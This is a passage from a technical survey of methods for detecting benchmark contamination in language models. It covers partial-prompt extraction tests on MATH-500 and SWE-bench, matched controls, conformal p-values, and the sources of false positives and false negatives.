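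Looking at single items avoids that problem. Among 31 models, the small Qwen-1.8B stood out by getting all five 5-token runs right in 223 training items of GSM8K, and in 67 training items and 25 test items of MATH, a set of competition problems. Aquila2-34B scored low on this measure, although its developers had accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set. It wrote "The answer is" where the official file has a row of hash signs. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) later ran the n-gram test on all of MMLU and HellaSwag and found that models got some of the flagged questions wrong.

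### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The clearest results from partial prompts come from tests of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem, without chat formatting, and let it continue by greedy decoding.

One MATH-500 problem asks for how many positive integers $n > 1$ it is true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given the first 40% of the problem, which stops at the word "is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued the same opening as a multiple-choice question about divisors.

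The researchers scored the completions by exact match and by ROUGE-L, which gives credit for words that appear in the right order even with others in between. If $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, and the texts have $g$ and $t$ words, the usual form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{g + t}$$

Suppose a model ended the question above with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect cube". This ending has eight words and the original has nine. Seven words match in order, so the score is $14/17$, or 0.82. The exact match correctly fails, because the new ending makes it a different question.

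Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra training in mathematics, gave the highest figures. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly:

| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC (83) | 36.1 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
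| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder of 273 MATH-500 problems. It reproduced none from AIME 2025 or the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, both of which appeared after its release. The contrast between the 2024 and 2025 AIME is especially useful because the competition's style stays the same from year to year, although 30 problems is a small sample. The pattern is less sharp in the ROUGE-L scores. With the same 60% shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78 out of 100 on MATH-500, but it also scored 33 on LiveMathBench, which it could not have memorised. A plausible continuation scores about 30 even without memorisation.

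The 80% column is less trustworthy, since even Llama could finish some problems from 2025. The last fifth of an AIME problem may be just a request to find $m + n$, and Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, recommends showing at most 60% of a problem. A low figure can also mislead, since Anand found almost no model-specific recall in two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

Qin and colleagues found no leaked MATH-500 items in any of the four newer base models they tested. This is compatible with the Qwen2.5 results, partly because the models differ. Also, a model may be able to produce the endings of hundreds of MATH-500 problems when shown the beginnings, yet have no tendency to write one problem after another.

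### Answers to unfinished questions

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer to the original problem. A model that has read only 60% of a question shouldn't usually be able to answer it. These are the percentages of correct answers, again with greedy decoding and no chat format:

| Model and benchmark | Whole problem | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
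|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 63.8 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 7.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered four of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 whether it was given all of the text or less than half. On the 2025 problems, it did slightly better than this with the whole text, but answered none correctly once 40% of the text was missing.

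The paper compares Qwen's 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, which makes the difference look larger than it is. That Llama model solved only 1.6% of the *complete* problems in this set-up, so its failure on partial ones is uninformative. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had post-training, is a fairer comparison. It kept about a third of its accuracy when given 60% of each problem, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. The difference is still large, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved 15% of the partial problems, so a model can sometimes fill in the missing part sensibly or reach the right number by accident.

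### Random rewards and a clean test

These findings were relevant to a puzzle in reinforcement learning. In the kind used here, a model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Several studies had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models hardly improved. Qwen may have already had strong mathematical skills that almost any training would bring out. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out memorised answers instead.

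They first reproduced the effect. Random rewards noticeably raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did rewards for agreeing with a wrong answer that the model often gave. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. Much of Qwen's apparent improvement came from getting used to the official chat format. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.6% with that format and 72.2% without it.

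To remove contamination, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions at random, with 1 to 20 steps. They called the result RandomCalculation. No such expression could have been in Qwen's training data except by coincidence. The answers run to many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always have been 0. They used a graded reward instead, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the true one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

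$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

An answer of 100.2 where the truth is 100 earns about 0.9.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems, with 300 held back, in separate runs for 5-step and 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random and wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded in place of right ones.

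The paper also explains how random rewards might strengthen memorisation. The training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, here to 20% either way. With random rewards, the average push is upwards for a token that has fallen below its lower limit and downwards for one that has risen above its upper limit. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. A token that starts at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains. This would tend to favour memorised answers, because they consist largely of high-probability tokens.

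These results do not rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues conclude that they do. Besides being newer than MATH-500, RandomCalculation requires different skills, because it consists of long sums with decimal answers rather than competition problems, and the reward was also different. The proposed mechanism would also strengthen a confident answer that the model had worked out for itself. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a better control. Even so, a model that can recite half of a benchmark is a poor choice for studying how training affects reasoning. The researchers' advice to use uncontaminated tests and more than one family of models holds whichever explanation is right.

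### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A programming benchmark divides naturally into the problem description, which the model sees, and the reference fix and tests, which it does not. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified tested whether models could recall the hidden part. GPT-5 prompted three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, and could rewrite each model's instructions, the question and even the first words of the reply. A judge model graded every response for contamination, from "none" to "strong", and people reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

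In the published transcripts, whether an output counts as a match depends heavily on the matching rule. For one Django problem, GPT-5.2 added the same two lines as the reference patch but put them a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. There they would reject some valid logins. OpenAI describes this output as the exact fix, but an exact comparison of the two patches would fail. For another problem, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a patch that matches the reference almost line for line, but the model got the problem's one-line title slightly wrong.

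OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many of the 500 problems produced strong cases, so the number could be five or 300. Even that count would have been hard to interpret, because a questioner that adapts to each reply finds more memorised material than a single fixed prompt does.

OpenAI also argues that the leaks raised scores. Its engineers had reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that require a particular function name or check for behaviour missing from the description, which gives an advantage to a model that has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The argument is plausible for one of these, the Django problem, because the model recalled the required parameter. OpenAI gives no comparable evidence for the other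 30, and it reports no comparison of success rates between leaked and clean problems.

Tests with fixed prompts can measure how often models succeed. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* gave models a problem description but no access to the project, and asked them to name the file that contains the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests memory, but perhaps only of the projects, which are popular and would be in the training data even without the benchmark.

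Qin and colleagues ran a similar audit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which hidden tests check a model's work on computer tasks. They asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received, and a judge checked its answers for rules that exist only in the hidden tests. The judge found such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3. On a task that asked for harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests enforce. A better model may also be better at guessing what a test will check, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

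### SWE-bench Pro and later screens

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The same probing had found some contamination there, but it was much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a further audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The faults were mostly in the tests and descriptions, so this finding was not evidence of memorisation.

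Anthropic has checked for memorisation in the solutions its model writes during an ordinary test, without asking the model to recall anything. The system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the method. According to *swe bench*, a page of outside notes on the card, a Claude model reads each patch and gives a probability between 0 and 1 that it came from memory. The Claude model counts copied code and distinctive comments towards memorisation, but not overlap that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler rule-based check runs alongside it. *Section 6*, from the same notes, reports that the SWE-bench results held up at every filtering threshold. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

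This kind of screen can produce a rate for the whole benchmark, and it examines the same output that was scored. However, it depends heavily on the judge, and it will miss a model that has memorised the idea of a fix but writes it differently.

Chat models also make plain partial prompts harder to use. *KMMMU* (2026), which describes a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of each question and its image. It used only questions longer than 150 tokens, to avoid testing on stock instructions. It ran the test with and without the name and year of the exam, and found no strong evidence of memorisation. But the models usually did not try to continue the text faithfully, so the result shows little about what they could have recalled.

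## False positives: reproducing text the model never saw

A model may complete a benchmark item correctly just because the text is easy to predict. In research from 2025 and 2026, prediction alone succeeds at rates from almost zero to more than half, depending mainly on how much text the model has to produce.

### Why unseen text can be easy to complete

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested how OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia passages newer than its training data. The model got the first token right in 58% of cases, compared with 65% for passages from its training data. On the unseen passages, it got the first ten tokens right in under 2% of cases and the first 50 in 0.02%.

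Some endings are predictable because many documents share them. Anand counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training corpus. A model that has learned this common ending for mathematics problems can reproduce it at the end of a problem it never saw.

Other endings can be worked out from the text before them, even if they are long and look random. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for $2^{100}$. The answer has 31 digits, too many to guess at random, but a model that can do the arithmetic will produce all of them without having trained on the question.

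Prediction is even easier in the preceding-items test, because the model can infer the format and kind of content from the earlier items. Suppose a geography benchmark asks for the capital of each country in alphabetical order. After five items, the last about Austria and Vienna, a model could write the next question, about Azerbaijan, and its answer, Baku, word for word. This would show that the model can recognise a list and knows some geography, but it would be weak evidence that the benchmark was in its training data.

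A tester who adapts the prompt to the target can cause false positives too. One published method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports a trial of this method on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed rule for success. The method worked for a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation, but also for a remark that Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. This concern also applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5 could see the correct fix and OpenAI did not report running the same procedure on fixes that the tested models could not have seen.

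### Matched controls and the conformal test

A tester can measure the effect of prediction by running the same procedure on matched controls, texts of the same kind, format and length that the model cannot have trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns this comparison into a statistical test. Every text gets a score, which is higher if the model generates the text more readily. The score can be the probability $p_z$ of generating the exact text, or simply 1 for success and 0 for failure under greedy decoding. The tester scores $N$ controls, $W_1$ to $W_N$, and then computes a conformal p-value for each text $s$ under suspicion:

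$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \left|\{\, i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s) \,\}\right|}{N + 1}$$

This is the text's rank among all $N+1$ scores, divided by $N+1$. If $s$ were an unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, so the chance of a p-value of 5% or less would be at most 5%. The test ranks tied controls ahead of $s$, which makes it more cautious.

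Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.002 to the likeliest of 19 controls and less than 0.001 to each of the others. A suspected text with a probability of 0.01 is likelier than every control, so its p-value is $1/20$, or 5%. A text with a probability of 0.001 is less likely than one control, so its p-value is $2/20$, or 10%. A tester who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% would call the first text memorised and make no claim about the second. The tester could not use a stricter rate with only 19 controls, because the smallest possible p-value with $N$ controls is $1/(N+1)$.

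The test can also be written as a threshold. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, let

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor, \qquad \alpha_N = \frac{K}{N+1}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the $K$-th highest control score, and a text counts as memorised only if its score is strictly above $\tau$. The test guarantees a false-positive rate of $\alpha_N$, which can be slightly lower than the target. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, so $\tau$ is the fifth-highest control score.

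The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. In the example with 5,000 controls, 95% of such sets would give a threshold with an actual false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee also applies to each text separately, so a tester who checks 1,000 unseen items at a rate of 5% should expect up to 50 false claims. With the standard correction for multiple tests, 5,000 controls are enough to keep the chance of even one false claim below 5% for only 250 items.

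If the controls are harder to predict than the suspected texts, the threshold will be too low and the tester will claim memorisation too often. Any controls that were in the training data can raise the threshold and cause the tester to miss real memorisation.

For a whole collection of texts, the same comparison gives a calibrated memorisation rate:

$$M(\tau) = G(\tau) - \text{FPR}(\tau)$$

$G$ is the share of training texts that score above the threshold, and FPR is the share of unseen texts that do. Nobody can score all unseen text, so the researchers subtract $\alpha_N$ instead of the true FPR.

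### Wikipedia passages from before and after the cutoff

The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued the text by greedy decoding. The floor in the table is the false-positive rate $\alpha_N$ that the controls can guarantee.

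| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

At ten tokens, the floor is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. A study that tested only training passages would have put all 7.54% down to memorisation. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced just one of the 5,000 controls, and that passage turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. (The floor is 0.04% and not 0.02% because the formula adds one to the count.)

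The two rows have very different false-positive rates, so the larger difference at ten tokens does not show that short suffixes work better. To compare the lengths fairly, the researchers used the model's probabilities and set the false-positive rate to about 0.1% for both. The calibrated rate was 1.06% for ten tokens and 2.64% for 50. A ten-token training suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because so many unseen suffixes of that length were easy to predict. A 50-token suffix needed only a probability above 0.0000089. A tester with access to probabilities can therefore find evidence of memorisation in long items that the model would almost never write out in full.

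A search of the 5,000 controls found 12 that contained older text. At the strictest false-positive rate, the highest control score sets the threshold. Removing the 12 controls raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes at this setting from 0.44% to 3.06%, so they had hidden most of the memorisation that the test could detect. New benchmarks can also contain older text. Anand notes that similar versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME were online before the competition.

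### A realistic number of attempts

The same researchers compared four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They first removed quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which one of the newer books, a *Hunger Games* novel, quotes repeatedly. They then set each threshold at the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage of the newer book.

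For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and effectively none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to generate with 95% certainty. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model has retained information about the passage, but in practice sampling will never produce it.

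*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore proposes a definition with two conditions. For a fixed procedure, a budget of $n$ attempts and a tolerance $\delta$, a text is extractably memorised if

1. its score is above the threshold set by matched controls, and
2. the procedure generates it within $n$ attempts with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

With a budget of 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions.

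The test that Sainz and colleagues proposed for benchmarks has no equivalent of the first condition. It easily meets the second when the tester uses greedy decoding, because one attempt is enough.

### False positives in partial-prompt tests

Anand measured false positives in the partial-prompt test on seven open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Anand followed Wu and colleagues' procedure on MATH-500, giving the models the first 40%, 60% and 80% of each problem. A problem was flagged if the continuation had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75. The table shows the percentage of problems flagged after a 60% prefix. It leaves out two DeepSeek models, whose results were close to those for Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

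| Model | All problems | At most 8 words left | At least 25 words left | Flagged after comparison with other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

Every model was flagged much more often when little of the problem remained after the prefix. Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of flags came from problems with at most eight words left. Such problems make up 36% of MATH-500 when the prefix is 60% of the problem, and 73% when it is 80%.

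Long text is harder to recite without error even when it is memorised, so the decline does not prove that the flags on short endings were false. The controls, the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, provide better evidence. Testing seven models on each problem gives 420 model-problem pairs. No pair produced an exact match at prefixes of 40% or 60%, but 8.6% did at 80%. The ROUGE-L rule was less reliable, flagging 2.1% of pairs at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. Three of the models might have trained on the 2025 problems, but the 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, and the exact-match rate on those alone was still 6.2% at 80%.

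These controls support the strongest result on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of problems exactly, because Wu and colleagues used exact match and a 60% prefix. However, the evidence that this setting produces no false positives is a little weaker than it looks. Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for the true rate treats the 420 pairs as independent, although they come from only 60 problems. For any one model, no matches in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. AIME problems are also usually longer than MATH-500 problems, so a 60% prefix leaves more text to complete. New problems with endings as short as those in MATH-500 would have been a better control. Even so, a false-positive rate of a few per cent could not explain exact completions of more than half of MATH-500.

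Before the main experiment, Anand predicted that endings shared by many problems would explain at least 30% of the flags. To test this, Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. Shared style could explain a flag if the continuation was about as close to some of those endings as to the true one. Only 21% of the 384 flags met this criterion. Anand attributes most of the remaining flags on short endings to the individual problem, for example when it ends with a request for a quantity it has already defined. Removing stock phrases would therefore leave most of the false positives in place.

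### Comparing model families

An ending that several unrelated models reproduce is probably easy to predict, but memorisation is more likely if only one model reproduces it. Anand calls a flag specific when the tested model scores at least 0.75 and the median score of models from other families is below 0.5. Half of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flags were specific, compared with at most 20% of those for Olmo 3 and the Qwen3 models (last column of the table).

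The specific rate also changed little with prompt length. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when the prefix was lengthened from 40% to 80%, the share of problems flagged by ROUGE-L alone rose from 13.0% to 35.8%, but the specific rate rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%. Nearly all of the increase in the ROUGE-L share came from problems that other models could finish too.

This method needs no new test items, but it assumes that the other models have not memorised the benchmark. If a popular benchmark was in every developer's training data, all the models might reproduce it, and the comparison would wrongly count memorised text as predictable. The specific rate for Qwen2.5 may be too low for this reason, because four of its five comparison models are related to it. Two belong to Alibaba's later Qwen3 family, DeepSeek built two more on Qwen2.5-Math, and only the fifth, Olmo 3, is unrelated.

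The opposite error is possible if the tested model is better at mathematics than the others and can work out endings that they cannot. Matched controls avoid this problem because they compare the tested model with itself.

### Completions of text removed from the training data

Two papers from 2025 question whether extraction shows memorisation. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so in 151,598 cases. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

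The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the original training data for a random selection of the completed sequences and found near-copies of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share to about 1%. The sequences that the models could still complete were increasingly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

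The 40% figure is a share of the sequences that the first model had already completed, which are a small and unusual part of the corpus, so it is not a false-positive rate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-copy version of the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found that many of the completed texts were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, so deleting the exact copies removes little of the information.

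Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies. They took recent texts that existing models were very unlikely to have trained on, made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each, and trained the models on those copies. When half of the tokens in each copy were replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce one of the original texts word for word. A dishonest developer could use this method to train on a benchmark, and a search for shared n-grams would miss the contamination that an extraction test correctly detected.

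Morris and colleagues make a more general argument. A model can be induced to output almost any string, and limiting the prompt to the true prefix does not show whether the output came from memory or from general ability. They propose measuring memorisation in bits, by comparing the tested model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that has learned the general patterns of the data. Their estimate for a text $x$ simplifies to

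$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\; p(x \mid \theta)\}}{p(x \mid \theta)}$$

If the tested model gives a text a probability of $2^{-10}$ and the reference model gives it $2^{-40}$, the tested model has memorised 30 bits of it. If both models can calculate $2^{100}$, they both give the answer a high probability, so the measured memorisation is close to zero.

Morris and colleagues also trained small models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. With very little training data, the models could reproduce every training sequence from a 32-token prefix. As the amount of data grew, the extraction rate for training text fell until it almost exactly equalled the rate for unseen text. They conclude that, in a large enough dataset without duplicates, general ability explains all successful extraction.

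*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that neither study removed near-copies of training data from the text it treated as unseen. If a near-copy was in the training data, completing the text reflects memorisation. It adds that a failed comparison under one procedure does not undermine a calibrated claim under another.

The reply works well against the first experiment of Liu and colleagues, whose own search found the near-copies. They use the result mainly to argue that shared n-grams are a poor definition of what was in the training data, and they report that successful completion and presence in the training data largely coincide. The disagreement mostly disappears for benchmarks, because a close copy of a benchmark item in the training data already counts as contamination, so only completions of patterns are false positives.

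This objection works less well against Morris and colleagues. Near-copies may have raised their rate for unseen text, but their conclusion rests on finding equal rates for training text and unseen text, which is itself a matched comparison with a calibrated rate of about zero. Their finding is compatible with the Wikipedia result because the amount of repetition differs. Their models trained on data without duplicates, while websites copy Wikipedia widely, and OLMo 2 reproduced its training passages far more often than the controls. Items from a popular benchmark also tend to appear in many places. The two papers do show that a correct completion alone does not establish memorisation, which is also the premise of the calibrated test.

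### Endings that are likely after any prompt

Collecting good controls is laborious, and Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a correction that needs none. In their example, a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name is a common placeholder, so the model might produce it after many other prompts as well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a suffix $s$ after a prefix $p$ is

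$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

It can be high because the suffix is common in general, or because the suffix and the prefix are strongly connected. Tiwari and colleagues count only the second case as memorisation. They require $P(s \mid p)$ to exceed a threshold $m$, and they also require

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The estimate of $P(s)$ is the average probability of the suffix over 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The ratio is only 3 for "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", a figure from the Watergate affair, but 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club".

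In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names. In a sample from a public data-extraction challenge, with 50-token suffixes, about 40% failed, although each sequence occurs only once in the training data. These figures depend on $n$, which the researchers set to the average ratio for sequences they knew to be easy to predict. This choice does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

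The correction works well for stock endings but less well for endings that the prompt determines. The sequence "50, 51, 52" is unlikely after a random prefix and almost certain after a list that counts up to 49, so the ratio of the second probability to the first is very high even if the model has not memorised the text. Anand's results suggest that this second kind of ending causes most of the false positives on mathematics problems. In the preceding-items test, random web text would be a particularly poor source of prefixes, because almost any item becomes likelier once the model has seen the format. Groups of new items in the same format would work better, but the tester would then need controls after all.

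### The worked example with controls

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic problems, the tester sampled 200, and the model reproduced 40 of them exactly when given the five problems before each one. Suppose the tester now has the same writers follow the same instructions to write 205 new problems after the training cutoff. The first five serve only as context, so the other 200 are controls, each with five new problems before it. With the same format, decoding method and matching rule, the model reproduces 12 of the controls.

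$$\frac{40}{200} - \frac{12}{200} = 20\% - 6\% = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

Both rates come from samples, and the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 8 to 21 points, using a standard method that combines their Wilson intervals. The excess is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Adding one to the count of controls, as in the Wikipedia experiment, would change the estimated excess only slightly, to 13.5 points.

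The excess does not identify which of the 40 problems the model had memorised. Under greedy decoding, every reproduced problem has a score of 1, and so do 12 of the controls. Each of the 40 therefore has a conformal p-value of $13/201$, or 6.5%, so the tester could not call any individual problem memorised at a false-positive rate of 5%. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester might be able to separate problems reproduced with high probability from those reproduced with low probability.

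Attributing the 14-point excess to training on the benchmark requires three assumptions. First, the new problems must be as easy to predict as the old ones for a model trained on neither. If the writers used longer sentences or more varied names in the new problems, those problems would be harder to predict and the excess would be too large. Second, the new problems must be new in substance, because problems adapted from an old textbook could be in the training data, which would make the excess too small. Third, training on the benchmark must not have stopped the model from completing problems it could otherwise have guessed.

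Even if all three hold, 14% is not the share of problems that the model has memorised. Some of the problems that it could have guessed may be memorised as well, and the subtraction removes them. If memorised problems were no easier or harder to guess than the others, the share $c$ that the model can reproduce from memory would satisfy

$$0.20 = 0.06 + (1 - 0.06)\,c$$

which gives $c \approx 14.9\%$. The correction is small here because the model guesses few problems. On a benchmark where it could guess half of the items, the same excess of 14 points would correspond to a share of 28%.

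## False negatives: contaminated items that are not reproduced

A contamination ratio near zero can mean either that the benchmark was not in the training data or that it was but the model did not reproduce it. To reproduce an item, a model must have memorised the wording, the tester's prompt must resemble the text that came before the item in training, and the model must still tend to continue a text instead of commenting on it. If any of these conditions is not met, the test can miss a contaminated item.

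### Items the model did not memorise

Extraction rates rise with repetition, model size and prompt length, so an item that appeared only once or twice in a small model's training data is the least likely to be detected. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and identified eight assumptions behind their methods. One is that a model using greedy decoding will complete any text it was trained on when prompted with the beginning. The reviewed studies that tested this assumption found that it does not always hold.

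The review also reports its own experiments, which compare items from the training and test portions of the same datasets. It measures success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item (one in the training data) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sets of scores for seen and unseen items,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|S^+|\,|S^-|}\sum_{a \in S^+}\sum_{b \in S^-}\left(\mathbf{1}[a > b] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a = b]\right)$$

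If two seen items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unseen items score 0.5 and 0.1, the seen item scores higher in three of the four seen-unseen pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The researchers tested for verbatim memorisation by counting how many of an item's tokens were among the model's 5, 15 or 25 most probable choices, which is much more lenient than requiring an exact match. The AUC on pre-training data was still only 0.48 to 0.59 across the four subsets they report in detail for Pythia and OLMo 2. Near-copies shared between the training and test portions may partly explain the low AUC.

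With fine-tuning data, by contrast, perplexity separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly in one medical dataset (AUC 0.99), while the token count did no better than guessing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gives every token a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. Average perplexity was 1.4 for seen items and 3.0 for unseen ones. The model probably ranked the true token near the top for both, so only the probabilities distinguished them.

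Anand looked for a link between exposure and reproduction in Olmo 3. Its developers removed MATH from the later stages of training but not from pre-training. Because the Olmo 3 corpus had no searchable index, Anand searched the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough. Of these 346 problems, 183 had their passage in the corpus, typically three times.

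Olmo 3 was no more likely to complete problems that the search found in a large web corpus than problems it found in neither of the corpora searched. With 60% of each problem shown, the partial-prompt test flagged 1 of the 28 problems in the first group and 16 of the 163 in the second. Anand concludes that predictability explains the flags better than memory does. The result can't give a false-negative rate because nobody knows which of the problems Olmo 3 was trained on.

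### Contamination planted in small models

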